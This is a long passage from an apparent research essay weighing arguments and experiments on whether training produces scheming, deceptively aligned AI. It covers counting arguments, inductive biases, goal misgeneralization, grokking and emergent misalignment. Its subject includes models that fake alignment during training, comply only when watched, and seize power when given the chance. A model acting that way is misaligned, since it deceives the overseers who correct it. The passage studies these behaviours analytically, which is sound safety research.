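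This count could still favor schemers, because having some long-term objective, which is all they need to share, might take few bits to specify. Hubinger treats the absence of overfitting as the reason to expect deception. He argues that if training finds simple patterns that account for a lot of data, it may well find deception, which he regards as one such pattern.

Belrose replied that this weighting doesn't treat programs equally, because it gives shorter ones exponentially more probability. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both descriptions are correct, but neither justifies using the weighting as a model of training.

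Belrose's more serious objection is that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. If a program-length prior does favour schemers, Belrose takes that as a reason not to model real training with it. Hubinger responded that he had used the prior only to expose a mistake in the essay's logic. He agreed that real inductive biases aren't purely about simplicity, but he considers assuming so a reasonable first approximation because networks generalize.

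Hubinger's reply answers the overfitting parallel, because at least one way of counting gives the right answer about overfitting, so the parallel doesn't refute every counting argument. The reply is much weaker as a case for expecting schemers. Hubinger argues that schemers are common because a short program could specify what they share, but the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to neural networks doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common.

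The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hubinger accepts that counting functions doesn't work. He would be happy to count settings of a network's weights, but thinks nobody understands weight space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect such a prior to a property like deception, and Belrose had never seen anyone make an argument that did.

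Counting weight settings would also undermine the premise that there is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal. Many weight settings compute the same function, so the comparison should be between the volumes of weight space that aligned models and schemers occupy.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we divide them only into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

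They also mention the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes. In one version, the sides measure up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. Indifference over side lengths, which treats them all as equally likely, gives ½. But the faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and a 1 cm cube has faces of 1 cm², so indifference over areas gives ¼. Indifference over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives ⅛.

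Counting goals also gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide models into schemers and non-schemers, each group gets a probability of 50%, but if we list every long-term goal separately, schemers get almost all of the probability. Belrose and Pope argue that coins and dice don't support the principle of indifference, because people make them so that each side is equally likely.

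In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith grants that the principle has philosophical problems but asks what should replace it when we know very little. He returns to Bob, who now lives in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, Carlsmith thinks we should assign a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food, even though Bob surely didn't pick a restaurant at random.

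Suppose we then learn that Bob recently had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Counting the options would have led us to the wrong prediction about his leisure, but Carlsmith doubts that this is much evidence about his dinner. Similarly, he argues that scheming needn't be unlikely just because SGD doesn't overfit.

If we had seen Bob seek out a Mexican restaurant among many Chinese ones in another city, by contrast, we would have evidence of a preference relevant to where he eats dinner. To use overfitting as similar evidence, critics have to name a property that SGD prefers and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith considers a few candidates. One is behaving similarly on training data and new data, but this doesn't clearly exclude schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Another is simplicity, which might explain why networks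 generalize but might also favour schemers.

Carlsmith is right that critics need such a property before they can treat generalization as evidence against scheming. But a single round of golf understates the evidence against counting, because networks have generalized on many tasks where a count of functions predicted failure. If Bob had ignored the counts on hundreds of outings, we would stop using them to predict his dinner. We would then have little idea where he ate, so we could not be almost certain that he avoided Chinese food.

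Carlsmith also gives a case where indifference seems sensible. If one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability near 1 in 1,000 for any particular resident seems reasonable. Residents are the obvious units to count in that case, but goals don't come in units that everyone would count the same way.

### Whether a goal is a separate part of a network

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted principle of indifference that applies only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. This restriction could justify counting goals. Suppose a network had a slot that held its goal, and separate machinery that pursued whatever was in the slot. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so we could assign equal probability to each goal without assigning equal probability to each behaviour, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

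Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are basic in this way, which they call "goal realism". They think a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that "goal" is a label people apply to some patterns in the resulting behaviour. In a later comment, Belrose described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", which readers don't need if they already reject indifference.

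They argue that a goal slot, meaning machinery that could pursue any goal, would be inefficient. It would have to store information that its current goal doesn't require, and training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

Even an explicit internal objective might not be a goal in the worrying sense. Critics of the counting argument imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital.

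Carlsmith's counterexample is ordinary human planning. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he mentally represents both the goal and how the ticket serves it. He thinks that if models become as goal-directed as people who plan like this, they have goals in a fairly strong sense. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a weaker sense. Another commenter pointed out that evolution didn't train the parts of organisms separately either, yet organisms are very modular. So the way engineers train a network doesn't determine whether it develops separate parts.

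The dispute also covers what happens when conditions change. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since both aims would have fed it equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact of the matter, and that training, like evolution, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter objected that evolution favoured having offspring, yet South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Belrose replied that the modern world wasn't a relevant scenario for evolution, whereas AI systems face only a mild change between training and use, and developers often retrain them on new data.

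That answer is reasonable for systems whose work stays close to their training. But it doesn't cover the case that matters most for scheming, in which a model has a real opportunity to gain power and never had one in training. Two models can behave identically until they get that opportunity and then behave differently, whether we call the difference between them a goal or a habit.

One commenter sketched a system for which the counting argument would be stronger. The system predicts the consequences of a huge number of possible actions, scores each action by a weighted sum of those predictions, and chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose training adjusts only the weights, which act as the system's goal. The system can perform well if its goal tracks the reward almost perfectly, or if its goal is some long-run outcome and it earns reward in order to survive training. It has to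 predict many long-run outcomes but needs only one prediction of the reward, so a goal picked at random from those that perform well would probably make the system a schemer.

The commenter acknowledged that this assumes a goal slot, a system that knows what the slot contains, and tasks on which it can succeed only by reasoning explicitly about its training. It also assumes that training chooses among the successful goals more or less at random. We can't determine whether real networks come close to this design by counting goals, because that depends on the networks' mechanisms.

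### Biases that might count against schemers

Belrose and Pope also argue that known inductive biases make scheming unlikely. They write that deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones, while scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning that a shallow network would struggle to carry out. Networks also favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it is no longer in a test and could escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

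A commenter replied that these biases might prevent scheming within a single pass through a network but don't limit a whole system in the same way. Systems built on language models can already reason at length by writing out the steps, and a different prompt can change their behaviour greatly. The response was that each pass still imitates the training data, so a model will scheme only where the data make scheming likely.

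That response is most convincing for models trained only to predict text, which are not the main concern. Hubinger also considers deceptive alignment unlikely in such models, and Carlsmith's 25% estimate doesn't apply to them. Belrose and Pope argue that reinforcement learning, too, is mostly imitation of a distribution of behaviour, and that rewards adjust which behaviour the model imitates. If so, much depends on which behaviour earns high reward on long tasks.

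They also write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing the way humans want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A commenter compared this to saying that the laws of ballistics favour the targets people want to hit, because otherwise guns would be useless. Guns are useful because gunners have learned to predict where a shot will land. On this view, the usefulness of deep learning is evidence that developers can often predict how a model will generalize, but it doesn't guarantee that they can in a new situation.

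These biases provide far less support than the 0.1% figure needs. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% takes evidence that is 333 times as likely if training doesn't produce a schemer as if it does. Starting from 50%, the factor is 999. Belrose and Pope describe the biases only briefly and don't estimate how strongly either one disfavours schemers. Their figure also covers a different event from Carlsmith's. It is for future AI systems in general, and Belrose clarified in the comments that it excludes cases where people deliberately train a model to scheme.

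### What each side would have to show

To make the count informative, its defenders would have to show that schemers fill a large share of the weight settings that perform well, and that real training selects settings roughly in proportion to their volume. Neither follows from the number of possible goals. *You Are What You Eat* explicitly treats the link to training as a hypothesis, which is that SGD at each step prefers the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer after seeing some number of examples.

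Measuring the volumes is a more practical starting point. Scherlis and Belrose could tell their badly generalizing image classifier from the normal one by its smaller volume, even when using only training images on which the two behaved alike. They hope such methods can eventually help detect scheming. But the bad classifier had the larger volume for much of its training, and its volume fell below the normal one's only after about 30,000 steps, so the comparison can depend on when researchers make it. A test of the counting argument would also need examples of schemers and non-schemers that perform equally well, and an estimate of the total volume of each kind.

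Critics who want a probability as low as 0.1% would have to name the property that training favors and define it without reference to scheming. They would then have to measure how strongly training favors it in large models after reinforcement learning on long tasks, and show that schemers that perform equally well lack it. They would also have to answer arguments that depend on the route training takes and not only on the count. Carlsmith points out that a model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its training, or that a schemer's goal might be the nearest one that earns high reward.

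Without such measurements, a wide range of estimates is hard to rule out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rates the path to deceptive alignment as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.

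## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data equally well

Nobody has measured how much of weight space schemers occupy, but researchers can use simpler rules to study which of two equally good rules training selects. They build training data that both rules fit, train a network on it, and test the network on inputs where the rules give different answers. The result reflects the inductive bias of the whole set-up, so these experiments rarely isolate the implicit bias of gradient descent.

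### One cut or four

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* defined simplicity before training any networks. It called one feature simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes using that feature alone. In one of its data sets, each input had 50 coordinates. Along one coordinate, positive and negative examples lay on opposite sides of zero, so a single cut separated them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 coordinates was enough to classify every example.

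To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values between examples, which broke its connection to the label. After they shuffled the simple coordinate, the network ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they shuffled all the complex coordinates at once, the score stayed at 1. Networks did not use the complex coordinates even when there were 249 of them.

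The same thing happened with images made by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Several standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In a further test, the simple coordinate could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex one, now with seven bands, could classify all of them. Networks trained on both kinds of coordinate still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. Networks of the same sizes scored 100% when trained on the complex coordinates alone. So training can favour a simple rule even when a complex rule fits better.

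The number of cuts predicted all these results, but the width of the margin did not, because a classifier that combined all the coordinates would have a much wider margin than one that used a single coordinate. These results don't contradict the margin theorems, which describe the limit of very long training and, for deep networks, don't guarantee the widest margin.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, objected that such tests lacked a general definition of a feature and so had to use partly artificial data. They defined features for networks with one hidden layer. Another measure of simplicity, from the 2025 saddle-to-saddle account, is the number of hidden units a function needs. A single cut would also count as simpler by this measure, but measures that agree on this example can disagree on others.

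### Counting or nesting parentheses

A network's depth can change which rule it learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could classify all the training strings correctly either by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The test used strings like "())(", which has two of each but closes a parenthesis before opening it.

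All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Their behaviour on the test strings depended mainly on the number of layers and weight decay.

| Layers | Rules the models learned | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counting, or a rule about the first symbol | All models count |
| 2 | Counting or nesting | More models check nesting |
| 3 | Counting or nesting | More models count |

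Description length doesn't predict this pattern. A program that checks nesting can keep a running count and reject the string if the count ever falls below zero or doesn't end at zero. A counting program needs only the final check, so it is shorter. Yet weight decay moved two-layer models towards the nesting rule. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings of the network and its training. Even with those settings fixed, some models with different random seeds learned different rules.

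The first-symbol rule accepts any string that starts with an opening parenthesis. It misclassifies half of the strings with unequal counts, so the models that followed it on the test strings can't have relied on it for strings like those in the training set. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on such strings. One-layer models that ended up counting often matched the first-symbol rule's test accuracy for part of training. Weight decay seems to remove such leftovers, since none of the one-layer models trained with it followed the rule.

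The researchers could often predict a model's rule by looking inside it while it processed ordinary strings. Models with attention heads that tracked violations of nesting usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings. But when the researchers disabled heads, they found that some kinds worked against the nesting rule. An internal structure can therefore be a good sign of how a model will behave without causing that behaviour.

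### Two ways to form an English question

Random seeds matter even more in a test that involves turning English statements into questions. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

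Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen built training sets in which every question fits both rules. They found that standard recurrent networks were clearly biased toward the linear rule, while networks with a tree-shaped architecture consistently learned the hierarchical one. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported the same linear bias in transformers. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues showed that transformers could still switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had learned to handle ordinary questions. Conclusions about an architecture's bias can therefore depend on when training stops.

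Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the choice also depends on sentences that aren't part of the question task. Their transformers learned to copy statements as well as to form questions. When all the copied statements had a relative clause between the subject and its verb, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 seeds learned it when all the copied statements had a relative clause only at the end, or when there was no copying. Every model scored 100% on ordinary questions.

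In Qin and colleagues' explanation, how simple a rule is depends on everything the network has to learn. To predict a verb that comes after a relative clause, the network has to connect it to a subject several words back, and a tree structure does this more efficiently than a rule about nearby words. Once the network has learned that structure for copying sentences, it can also use it to form questions. A rule that looks complicated for one task may therefore add little complexity to a network that already needs it for another.

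With mixed data, the outcome depended on the seed. When 10% of the copied statements had the clause at the end, runs that stabilized finished near either 0% or 100% on the separating test, while others kept switching between the rules. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions were steady and similar across seeds, so neither measure reflected these differences.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. With 90% of the statements favouring the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the separating test. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently but still differed in which rule they used. With some seeds, models learned the linear rule even when all the copied statements favoured the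 hierarchical one.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in addition. At each network size, they trained 200 networks with different random seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks handled the longer numbers well and others failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a researcher who trains only one network at each size could see a sudden jump in performance even where the probability of success had changed only a little.

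These experiments are good evidence of path dependence, at least in small networks, because the same architecture trained on the same data can learn opposite rules. They also show why a single run is a poor measure of inductive bias. If training leads to one rule with 80% of seeds, a single run has a one in five chance of suggesting the opposite preference.

### Reaching the coin or going right

In reinforcement learning, the two rules can be different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in CoinRun, a video game, with the coin usually at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization,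 in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Further tests supported "go right" over "go to the wall next to the coin". The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from the part that chose its actions, so even this simple agent didn't have a single goal guiding all its parts.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because its inductive biases favour the proxy's features or because the proxy gives more frequent feedback. They didn't rank the two goals by a measure of simplicity before training, so the result doesn't confirm that any particular measure predicts which goal the network learns.

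Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level also worked, since the agent then learned to reach the coin anywhere. But a maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner was harder to correct. It kept using the location as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

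Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour over shape and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If this showed that colour is simpler than shape for such networks, other maze agents should make the same choice.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze, with 100 trials of each. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The specific shapes and colours also mattered, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest.

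The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and in 89.7% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this coherence, because the agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time.

Most of the agents trained on two goals in succession, and the first goal still affected their choices after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's other features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict many of these effects with a simple model in which a few numbers represent how much the agent values each feature and are updated according to the reward during training.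 The model also made good predictions for types of training not included in the data used to fit it. But Brown and Young estimated how strongly each feature influences learning from the agents' behaviour, rather than deriving it from a general definition of simplicity.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found maze agents that went to the corner where the cheese usually lay, or to the dish it usually lay on, when the cheese was somewhere else. To prevent this, it proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret, the largest gap on any level between the reward they get and the most they could have got. This gives more weight to rare levels where going to the usual corner or dish earns little reward, but it can't help if no training level distinguishes those goals from reaching the cheese.

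Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues reported in *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026) that when all training is monitored, always complying can earn the same reward as complying only when watched, and training can strengthen a model's existing tendency to comply only when watched.

### Memorizing or generalizing

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats grokking, the delayed improvement on new data, as a competition between two circuits in one network. In the paper's main task, addition modulo 113, a memorizing circuit stores the training answers and a generalizing circuit computes the sum. Both circuits give the right answers on the training data, but only the generalizing circuit also does so on held-out sums.

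The training objective in their experiments was

log loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. The explicit penalty breaks the tie. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce the scores that a generalizing circuit produces with a norm of 10. Its penalty is then four times as large, so training can lower the objective by weakening the memorizing circuit and strengthening the other. The change comes late because the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

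A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs a larger norm as the training set grows, while a circuit that computes sums can keep the same norm. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples and less efficient above it.

This led them to predict an effect that nobody had reported. They took networks that had learned to generalize and trained them further on a small part of the original data. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on held-out sums fell from perfect to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay didn't affect where the drop occurred, as the theory also predicted. They then trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In at least six, accuracy clearly rose late in training but only to a middling level,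 which suggests that these networks used both circuits.

Efficiency is therefore one of the few notions of simplicity in these experiments that predicted new results. But the explanation relies on weight decay, so its success isn't evidence of an implicit bias. The efficiency of both circuits also varied widely with the random seed.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that after a network has fitted its training data, weight decay moves the weights along the set of zero-loss solutions in the direction that shrinks them fastest. Its smallest example has three weights and one training input, (1, 1, 1), with target 3. From every starting point, training first reaches the plane of exact solutions and then moves along it to weights of about (1, 1, 1), which correctly add the input's three numbers.

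The linear running example behaves the same way. Gradient descent from (1, 1) stops at (0.2, 0.6), but a little weight decay would then move the weights along the line of solutions to nearly (0.4, 0.2). However, smaller weights don't guarantee better predictions. The three-weight model succeeds only because the true rule happens to have the smallest norm.

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an implicit bias of gradient descent may have an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while the norm of their weights grew throughout training. This refutes the claim that grokking requires a falling norm. The result is less of a problem for an explanation based on efficiency, because log loss makes weights grow anyway, and a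 network's scores can grow faster than we would expect from its norm.

### Bad medical advice or harmful answers everywhere

Two rules can also fit the training data equally well when a large language model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller data set. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also follows fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. If all the training questions are medical, the data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers to everything". The model's answers to questions on other subjects show which rule it learned.

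*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, investigates why models learn the broad rule. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The researchers had difficulty producing a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the examples were bad. When only a twelfth were bad, the model was not broadly misaligned, but it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

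They succeeded by adding an explicit penalty to the training loss for changes in behaviour outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original chat model's on non-medical examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Training can therefore find a narrow solution, although ordinary fine-tuning finds the broad one.

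Soligo, Turner and colleagues kept the original weights of a 48-layer model fixed and trained small additions to its middle layer. The smallest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The others were low-rank adapters, which add a matrix of rank 1 or rank 32 to existing weights. For each type, they trained a broad and a narrow version and compared the two in three ways.

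- **Efficiency.** They multiplied the trained weights by various factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow version usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss.
- **Stability.** They replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − ε²) x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of x. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow version rose more than that of the broad version.
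- **Further training.** They started from the narrow version, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The model went back to being broadly misaligned.

The broad version had a lower loss than the narrow one on the medical training data, even after the researchers rescaled each to its best size. In the third comparison, gradient descent may therefore have left the narrow solution simply because a better fit was available, which doesn't require a bias toward one of several equally good solutions.

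Some of the difference in loss could come from the penalty, because training had to give up some accuracy on the medical data to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged. But a narrow rule can in principle fit just as well. A model that answered medical questions exactly as the broad version does, and all other questions as the original chat model does, would have the same loss on the medical data as the broad version. Such small additions to one layer may be unable to compute that combination, or training may have trouble finding it. In either case, the preference for the broad rule would come from inductive bias, including the concepts already present in the original model, and not from the data.

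The broad version reached a low loss with a smaller change in the weights than the narrow version, but its predictions were about twice as far from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. Which solution counts as simpler therefore depends on whether simplicity is measured by the change in weights or the change in behaviour.

One of the researchers suggested that the narrow rule has a higher loss because the model has to decide whether each question is medical and sometimes gets it wrong. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, even when they are rare. Suppose the broad model always gives the target answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions but only 0.001 on the rest, its average loss is 0.83, even though its average probability is higher. Others doubted this explanation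 because language models recognize medical questions easily and could treat uncertain cases as medical.

The data may also have made the broad rule unusually easy to learn. Another language model had written the bad advice in response to a short request for subtle misalignment, and behaving as if that request always applied might be simpler than applying it only to medicine. This can't explain every case, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people and still found broad misalignment. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore also weaken earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

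### Changing the learning schedule

A different route through training might reach a narrow solution without a penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested this with 29 learning schedules, which vary how the step size changes during training. Each run fine-tuned the same 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. In some schedules the step size fell smoothly, while in others it restarted or rose and fell in cycles.

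They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on other subjects. Language models scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for harmlessness. The table gives the largest advantage found in any such pair.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Alignment advantage | Harmlessness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 9.91 | 18.76 |
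| General user questions | 200 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Questions testing for harmful answers | 24 | 14.43 | 15.72 |
| Questions testing for harmful answers | 320 | 1.49 | 2.14 |

The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of the advantage in the small tests was probably noise. On the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, meaning that runs that fitted the financial data better were usually more misaligned. No schedule produced a model that was clearly less misaligned with an equal or lower loss.

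This result is evidence against a modest change of schedule being enough to avoid emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence about path dependence in general, because the schedules produced similar final losses and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, all the runs may have reached the same minimum. The test also used only one model, one data set and one kind of low-rank adapter.

Zhang and colleagues also used the original model's internal activity on each test question to predict how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning, and could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation. This fits the view that fine-tuning draws on patterns the model already has, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

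Training for longer can also undo attempts to keep the fault narrow. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) limited how much selected internal features could change during fine-tuning. This worked well to prevent emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned with further training, even though the limits were still in place.

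## Whether the proved biases say anything about goals

In those experiments, researchers wrote down both rules in advance and built inputs that separated them. Doing this for a schemer is hard, because the input that would expose it is a real opportunity to gain power. Arguments about hidden goals therefore rely on theory. A theorem about norms, margins or volume can be a premise in such an argument, but the argument also needs premises about how a network stores a goal, and so far those are weak.

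### An agent whose weights are its goal

In one very simple case the theorems do apply to goals directly. Suppose an agent scores each option by

w₁ × (coins collected now) + w₂ × (power kept for later)

and picks the option with the highest score. It has trained on one option, which offered two coins and one unit of power and earned a reward of 1. This is the linear running example again, with training input (2, 1) and target 1, except that the weights are now the agent's goal. Its score for (0, 1), one unit of power and no coins, tells us how much it values power for its own sake.

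Gradient descent started from zero gives that option a score of 0.2. Coordinate descent gives it 0, so the agent's scores depend only on coins. Label-noise SGD, with each coefficient written as a product of two weights, gives it 1, so the agent's scores depend only on power. If we measure power in units a tenth as large, gradient descent's score for the same option rises to 0.96.

So even if weights corresponded directly to goals, a proved bias would hold only for one optimizer, one parameterization and one choice of units. It would not establish a general result such as "training prefers harmless goals".

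### From weights to objectives

The margin theorem ranks a network's weight vectors, and the volume hypothesis ranks functions by how much of weight space they fill, whereas Hubinger and Carlsmith rank objectives. To draw conclusions about objectives from the first two rankings, we need a rule that takes a network's weights and returns its objective, if it has one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as an open problem and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any. It notes that in the meantime researchers can measure other things, such as the task difficulty at which the system fails half the time.

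We can't get a rule for assigning goals to functions from behaviour alone, because we can describe any system as pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does in each situation. Unless the definition of a goal excludes such goals, every function has one, and ranking goals is the same as ranking functions.

If we had a good definition of a long-term goal, someone who expects schemers could argue that training selects the shortest weight vector that performs well, and that the shortest one with a long-term goal is shorter than the shortest one without. The first premise goes beyond what Lyu and Li proved, since their theorem doesn't cover transformers and guarantees only a point that meets the necessary conditions for the widest margin. The second compares two lengths that nobody has measured.

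Critics of the counting argument need a similar link. Frequency bias, for example, is evidence against schemers only if a real opportunity to take over looks almost the same to the network as an ordinary training situation. If the two look very different, even a smooth function can behave well in one and badly in the other.

### What "simple" refers to

The common argument that training favors schemers, because it favors simple functions and a schemer's goal is simple, is valid only if "simple" means the same thing in both premises. The usual measures of simplicity often disagree.

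Different measures of simplicity can disagree. On the interval from 0 to 1, a single ReLU unit can compute a straight line with a slope of 1,000, or one with a slope between 0 and 1 that has thirty arbitrary decimal digits. The steep line has the shorter program, by roughly 100 bits, but the squared length of its weights is at least 2,000, while the other line's can be less than 2. Counting hidden units makes |x| simpler than the slow wave cos(2πx), which no finite number of ReLU units computes exactly, but counting frequencies makes |x| more complex.

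Hubinger's argument is about program length, measured in bits. Most of the theorems are about norms, and most of the results on the order of learning are about frequency or hidden units. None of them implies a preference for short programs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that appeals to "simplicity" leave out a step, even when they concern only prediction. Classical learning theory does connect a kind of simplicity to accurate prediction, but this simplicity is a property of the whole class of models under consideration. Suppose we fix a list of 1,000 classifiers before seeing any data, and one of them fits 1,000 random examples perfectly. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples is below 1%. This guarantee depends on the length of the list and would be the same if every classifier on it were an enormous lookup table. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number,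 α, but the class is so flexible that the theory provides no guarantee for it.

Explanations of deep learning instead rank individual functions by norm, smoothness or description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a ranking to good predictions as the classical theorem does for classes. The bounds that look like exceptions either use the norm to single out a class or work only when the chosen prior suits the data. Description length also depends on the language, since any given function has a short description in some language. In their view, calling low norm or low description length "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

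Several explanations have been proposed to fill the gap. Perhaps the world is simple, or the way people collect data introduces simple patterns, or networks suit the statistics of particular domains, such as photographs. None of these explanations helps us choose between goals that lead to identical performance in training.

Defenders of the simplicity argument could correctly reply that it requires only that training favours simple functions, not that those functions predict well. This weakens the objection somewhat. But Hubinger's evidence that training favours short programs is largely that networks generalize. If image networks generalize because their biases suit the statistics of photographs, their success is weak evidence about whether training favours the goal with the shortest description. Networks with random weights provide more direct evidence, but it concerns lists of 128 outputs,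 and nobody has identified an objective in any of those lists.

### Training that starts from a trained model

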